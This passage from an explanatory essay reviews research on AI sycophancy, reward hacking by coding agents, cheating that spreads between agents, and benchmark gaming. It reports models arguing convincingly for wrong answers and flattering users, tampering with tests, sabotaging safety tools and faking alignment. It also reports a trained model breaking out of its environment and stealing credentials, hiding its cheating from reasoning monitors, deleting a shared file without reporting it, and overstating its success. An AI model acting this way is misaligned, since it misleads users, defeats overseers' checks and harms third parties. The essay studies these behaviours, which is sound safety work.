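The models' accuracy barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval came from more convincing mistakes. The trained models invented better evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the checks the students thought of. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

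The reading results now look doubtful. The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward models never received the passages. In a re-run, the language model learned to choose the same option, either the first or the second, almost every time and to argue for it.

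The model could hardly become more accurate through this training, so it could gain approval only by sounding right. When the critics used a newer model and restored the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling, so the original result depended on the choice of model as well as on the cut passages.

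The critics re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of their critique, says they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result, where the code had cut short about a third of the problems. It also prints a reply from the original researchers, who say that many developers shorten texts in training and that real judges often have no time to check a long document. The point about judges is fair, but the experiment is better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the judge can find the right answer than of the general effects of training on human feedback.

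### What flattery does to people's judgement

Later studies have measured sycophancy in the models people use. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful plans and actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

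To find out how this affects people, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a model over eight rounds. The model affirmed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done. Those it affirmed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger among 1,605 people who imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a single reply. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

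The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the experiments had no neutral model. Part of the gap may have come from disapproval making people doubt themselves, rather than from flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral model. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. The two results are compatible, because people can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more, but the second is a reason to expect smaller effects than the first suggests.

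Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI model discussed a personal matter with it every other day. People with the sycophantic model ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others as before. The lower satisfaction went together with a narrower gap between how well they felt the model understood them and how well they felt people did.

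Flattery can also harm practical work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners looked for faults in machine-learning programs with help from a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. The more sycophantic one reinforced their misconceptions, and they relied on it too much and did worse.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found less harm. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing almost no matter what. About 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day week with one of these versions, and another 198 used one to improve emails they had written. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in how good the final emails were. The emails were short and fairly easy, so bad advice could do little damage.

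### Whether people prefer it

Many people prefer a sycophantic model. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic model 54.6% of the time, compared with a third for an even split. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to come back for advice.

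This is compatible with the evidence that people hate being cheated, and with a survey, cited by Naveed and Fain, in which truthfulness was the quality people most often said they wanted from AI, because people get angry at a cheat only if they notice it. Someone who loses money to a fake charity eventually finds out, but someone whose chatbot wrongly says that they behaved well may never find out, and has little reason to check such welcome news. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", and most of the beginners in *Invisible Saboteurs* did not notice anything.

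People can recognise sycophancy when asked to look for it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic more than two standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who realised that ChatGPT would validate any position and no longer knew which of its responses to believe.

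Obvious flattery is therefore not the most effective kind. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. It either kept a balanced view or moved towards theirs, and either praised them or kept a neutral tone. Moving towards people's opinions made the chatbot seem less authentic and lowered their trust when it also praised them, but raised their trust when its tone was neutral. Praise and agreement together may arouse suspicion, as the cookie with $2 did. A developer who trained away only the compliments could end up with a model that people trust more when it gives in to them.

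Not everyone who chooses a sycophantic model is making a mistake. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model tended to say it gave the most objective advice. Someone who wants to feel understood for ten minutes can get that from the sycophantic model. But people who want to know whether they should apologise lose out if they take its agreement as evidence that they needn't.

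### Remedies and what they cost

Restoring the old model removed the worst of the behaviour. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy before each release, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the figures looked good, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users choose between personalities. The two statements include no measurements of what these changes achieved.

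The tests and the power to block a launch deal directly with what went wrong in April. The other two plans still rely on users' approval. If users can choose a personality, many may choose the sycophantic one, as they did in the experiment. Long-term satisfaction may not reveal the problem either. Over the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly well understood by the sycophantic model. Their satisfaction with other people suffered, but a company is unlikely to measure that.

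Naveed and Fain tested an easier remedy, instructing the model to put accuracy before agreement and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing the model towards a wrong answer. With the instruction, the model still had the right answer at the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% without it. An instruction to agree lowered the figure to 8.7%. On ordinary questions without this pressure, all the versions were about equally accurate.

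On five-point scales, people rated the model with this instruction 0.78 points lower for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust than the model with no special instructions. A company that judged models by their ratings would have rejected the more reliable one. However, the versions told to be sycophantic did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary model, perhaps because it was already quite sycophantic. Developers who relied on ratings therefore had a reason not to reduce flattery, but little reason to add more.

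Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model worded it. If it was the wording, a kinder version might recover the lost approval. Cheng and colleagues have some evidence from an experiment that varied warmth separately from agreement. A warm tone made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or to how they rated the quality of a reply. But with a warm tone, people's trust in the adviser's integrity differed less between affirming and disapproving replies. Warmth may therefore help an honest model a little, and it doesn't seem to make a sycophantic one more harmful.

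Developers might also look for signs of deception inside the network. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write faulty programs. It did little better than guessing on their own models. A method that catches deliberate sabotage may miss errors that a model has learned to make convincing.

### Tact and flattery

Some of what these studies count as sycophancy may be ordinary tact. A friend who hears about a quarrel usually begins with sympathy, and even strangers endorsed the writer's actions in 39% of their replies to the general advice requests that Cheng and colleagues collected. The forum's verdicts are also an imperfect standard, since anonymous readers may judge more harshly than someone who knows both people. *User Detection and Response Patterns* reports that some users valued ChatGPT's validation, and that some compared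 it to principles of psychotherapy.

Tact affects how and when someone expresses a judgement, while flattery changes the judgement itself. One can tell them apart by asking whether the reply would have been different if the user had been in the wrong. This is also the test for whether evidence depends on the facts, and even a very gentle reply can pass it.

Naveed and Fain ran a similar test with 1,591 pairs of stories that told the same conflict from opposite sides. The ordinary model told both sides they were not at fault in 25% of the pairs, and the version told to agree did so in 63%. Even a tactful and honest adviser would sometimes clear both sides, because in some quarrels neither person has done anything wrong. But in most pairs the ordinary model did not clear both sides, so its verdict still depended partly on the facts. The instruction to put accuracy first lowered the rate only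 from 25% to 19%, a much smaller improvement than it made when a user was pressing for a wrong answer.

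## Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

Flattery can sway a person who rates answers, but not a program that runs code and checks the output. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development. They train coding agents, which are language models that can read files, write code and run it. The agent works on a programming task, and automatic tests then run its program on a few sample inputs. If the outputs match the expected ones, the agent earns a reward.

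The true goal V is working software, and the proxy M is passing the tests. Suppose a program should give the day of the week for any date, and the tests try five dates. An agent can pass by getting the calendar right, by recognising those five dates and returning the expected answers, or by altering the tests to accept anything. Researchers call the last two methods reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

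In 2016, an agent playing a boat-racing game for points learned to steer in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces a progression from accidents like this to cheating that looks deliberate.

Training can make cheating common even when it starts out rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of its attempts at a hard task, and cheating passes the tests 90% of the time while honest work passes 10% of the time. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes, cheating's share of attempts rises to 8%, then 45%, then 88% over three rounds. On an easier task, where honest work passes 80% of the time, three rounds raise it only to 1.4%.

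The risk is greatest when honest work rarely succeeds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training tasks with loopholes, and tasks that are impossible without cheating, account for a disproportionate amount of bad behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found that the rate of cheating ranged from 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model. Some models that didn't cheat on the standard tasks did so on harder versions.

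One defence is to keep some tests hidden from the agent. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared this with two other ways of detecting cheating and found that hidden tests added very little. A language model that read the agent's code was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous.

### What else a model learns from cheating

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of how cheating on tests affects the rest of a model's behaviour, described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. As expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined wrongdoers and pretend to accept safety rules, although nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help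 write code for the study, it tried to sabotage the work by producing a weak tool for detecting bad behaviour.

Training on human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming work. Someone who had only chatted with it would have thought it was fine.

Changing the instructions during training worked better. The model showed far less of the other bad behaviour when the researchers told it that it was allowed to cheat, and more when they strictly warned it not to. A likely reason is that a model rewarded for cheating after a warning learns to disregard instructions as well as to cheat. If the model has permission, cheating is within its instructions, so the reward doesn't strengthen disobedience.

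This method is called inoculation prompting. In separate work listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating, with prompts that asked for it, and the model did not learn to cheat. But Rogero notes that nobody understands well why the method works and that it has gaps. One 2026 paper, for example, found that common remedies can hide bad behaviour, which then appears only in particular contexts.

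Instructions given after training have a different effect. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model cheated 80% of the time. Asking it not to cheat made no difference, and asking it not to "reward hack" reduced the rate only to 70%. When METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, it cheated 95% of the time.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one of the company's large models on 80 real training environments (tasks with their tools and tests) that they knew had loopholes. In simulated security exercises, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get the answers. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and evade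 monitoring. Some of the simulations drew on real events, including one in July 2026 when OpenAI models under test went looking for the answers on another company's systems.

Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations, which is good evidence that rewarding the cheating caused the change. However, the researchers deliberately chose only flawed environments, and Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same security simulations.

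The two studies also found different kinds of harm. The 2025 model sabotaged safety research, whereas Qi and colleagues found no sign that their model did so or tried to preserve itself. Their model took harmful actions to get a high score but seemed well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. They warn that it would have been very hard to detect the problem with ordinary safety tests.

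Anthropic has found milder versions of this problem in its normal training. In February 2026 it noticed that a model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to raise its honesty score by adding excessive disclaimers. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments. In April it paused all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for loopholes, broken tasks or other faults. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automatic monitors as false alarms.

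### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly have agents work in teams and build on each other's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat.

The agents worked on programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code specially for them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission.

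| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the tests had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat after review by another AI model, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little, but the jump to 94% is too large to dismiss. Vaid also planted cheats in some records and changed one detail at a time, which tests cause and effect better than waiting for cheats to appear.

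A cheat might spread because it shows other agents how to pass, or because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed. There is evidence for both. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, which they could hardly have taken as permission. But when the record showed the same code with one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

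In teams whose record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, without any earlier example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and instructions without it.

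Seeing honest work fail also made agents more likely to cheat. When the record showed that six teammates had submitted honest code that failed, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Bevan and Hood expected gaming to spread among English health managers for much the same reason.

The habit carried over to new problems, but only within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%). This makes sense because nobody was training these agents, whereas in Anthropic's studies rewards changed the model itself, so the effects lasted. Accepted cheats could also have lasting effects if developers later trained models on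 the agents' work, but Vaid did not test this.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons with planted records, because agents near a cheater may have differed in other ways. For example, cheating neighbours were more common in later rounds. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on another only the planted agents cheated.

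Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. This supports Vaid's recommendation that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, although Gabor and colleagues' results suggest that hidden tests will miss some cheats.

About four-fifths of the agents were copies of a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and two open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An agent that can program well enough to find the fault therefore won't necessarily copy the cheat.

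### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, includes one of the newest measurements of cheating in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives agents 25 ordinary tasks in which they could cheat and reports the average share of runs in which they do. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

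| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's own page gives the figure for Gemini 4 Neon. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the three lowest rates, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the two highest.

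Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities like these many times a day. If an agent meets 100 of them and each decision to cheat is independent, the chance that it cheats at least once is about 55% at a rate of 0.8% and about 98% at a rate of 4.1%.

Another recent test found much more cheating. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety measured a cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, and Grok and Gemini models about three-quarters of the time. In both tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok, but an OpenAI model did best in the first test and neither of the top two models in the second came from OpenAI. A model's rate depends heavily on which temptations the testers choose.

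Gray Swan may also have a conflict of interest. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and that the company provides security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Gray Swan has no obvious reason to favour one client over another, since they include developers at both the top and bottom of the ranking, but independent replication would make the ranking more convincing.

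The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Of the three studies Rogero reviews, two found that more capable models generally cheated more, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. The third found that more capable models cheated less. Google's large reduction in cheating between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon also suggests that developers can reduce cheating while making better models.

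### Benchmarks as targets

Developers use some tests to train models and others, called benchmarks, to compare them. Customers and investors also rely on benchmarks, so a developer has good reason to want a high score. The true goal is a model that is better at programming, and the proxy is its benchmark score.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was for some time a leading measure of progress. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to the research group Epoch AI. Models had already seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

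Faulty tests distort high scores the most. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and the tests for 10 of them reject every correct program except the one the author had in mind. An agent that solves all 100 problems in its own way scores 90, while one that remembers the intended programs can score 100. Scores below 90 may still be a fair guide to programming ability, but any rise above 90 is more likely to come from memory or cheating than from better programming. This is extremal failure, as with Gao's reward models. Vaid's experiments apply the same principle deliberately, using faulty tests that an agent can pass only by cheating.

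Agents can also look up the answers. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Opus 4.8 might have solved some of those problems without looking up the fix, so scores under a stricter set-up are a better guide to how much the cheating matters. In one comparison, its score fell from 91.2% under the standard set-up to 82.0% under the stricter one.

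Cursor found that its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, and decided not to treat the model's standard score as reliable. This makes Cursor's findings more believable, because a vendor would usually prefer to publish the higher number. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model on METR's software tasks, so METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

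Some researchers now check benchmarks the way a security team checks software. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, list eight recurring flaws in benchmark design and use coding agents to search for ways to score without doing the tasks. This should remove the loopholes today's agents can find, though a more capable agent may find others. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked one route to known solutions during training, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

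### Whether these systems want the score or the task

Reward hacking alone doesn't show that a model wants reward. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that skips difficult tests out of learned habit, without considering how anyone will grade its work.

A low rate of cheating is ambiguous too, because a model that wants a high score may work honestly to get it. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to want to do the task or to want the score. In a test for cheating, a model that wants to do the task behaves honestly 99% of the time, and one that wants the score does so 90% of the time, because it has learned that graders penalise cheating. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model behave honestly once raises the probability that it wants to do the task from 50% to just 52%. Now suppose the model is sure nobody is grading it and cheating would make its work easier. If a model that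 wants the score would then behave honestly only 30% of the time, and one that wants to do the task still would 99% of the time, honest behaviour would raise the probability to 77%. These figures are invented, but they show why the model's beliefs about the grader matter.

Højmark and colleagues have evidence that a model's beliefs about what a grader rewards can change its behaviour. They asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training for a random odd number. A stray piece of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. In another test, the model promised a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found it couldn't complete its task without the tool. Its beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more late in training than they had earlier.

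These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't apply directly to the models with the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test. Developers could have lowered those rates in several ways.

Developers may have fixed the training environments where models learn to cheat. In the earlier example, removing a loophole stops a rare cheat from becoming common. A model that never learns the habit doesn't need its aim changed, though it might start cheating if it later encountered an open loophole.

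Developers may also have trained the models to be honest. Anthropic says that adding training meant to improve a model's behaviour substantially reduced both cheating and the pursuit of reward. Such training could give a model a real preference for doing the task. But *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* warns that a model that wants to please its grader might learn only that the grader wants good behaviour. It would then have no clear reason to behave well when it saw no grader.

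Worse, some models may have learned to hide their cheating. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. Vaid describes an experiment in which researchers penalised models in training whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in that reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention to do so. The absence of visible plans to cheat had become another proxy for not cheating. Developers can still use monitors to detect cheating, but rewarding a model for satisfying the monitor makes the monitor less informative.

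Evidence from ordinary use avoids part of this problem, because most users don't give the model a score. Rogero cites a study in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened checks on their work. Transluce found high rates of both and judged nearly 2% of the sessions to be severe cases. These agents probably had no score to gain at the time. They may have been following habits from training, or acting as though a grader were present.

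Another possibility is that a model cares too narrowly about finishing its task. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models attacked real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real.

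To test whether the model had weighed this evidence fairly, Anthropic showed each piece to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the exercise. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. When the researchers changed the original record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still continued the attack in most cases, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The prospect of finishing the task apparently affected how the model read the evidence, although no one else had set out to deceive it.

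One set of Anthropic's monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because the reasoning convinced them too that the surroundings were simulated. Von Hippel and Trivers suggested that self-deception helps people deceive others in a similar way, though there is no evidence that the model adopted the belief to deceive anyone. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

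The incidents show that the model wasn't pursuing the score or the task in the way its developers intended, which was to complete the exercise without harming anyone outside it. They don't show which of the two it was pursuing, because finding the hidden answer would have achieved both.

The evidence that some models pursue the score is strongest for versions of o3 and for the model that Qi and colleagues trained on flawed environments. It is still unclear whether the models that now cheat least also pursue it. Højmark and colleagues' method of changing what a model believes about its grader could help answer this. If GPT-6.2 Astra still did the task honestly when it believed that its grader rewarded cheating, that would be much better evidence that its aim had changed than a cheating rate of 0.8%.
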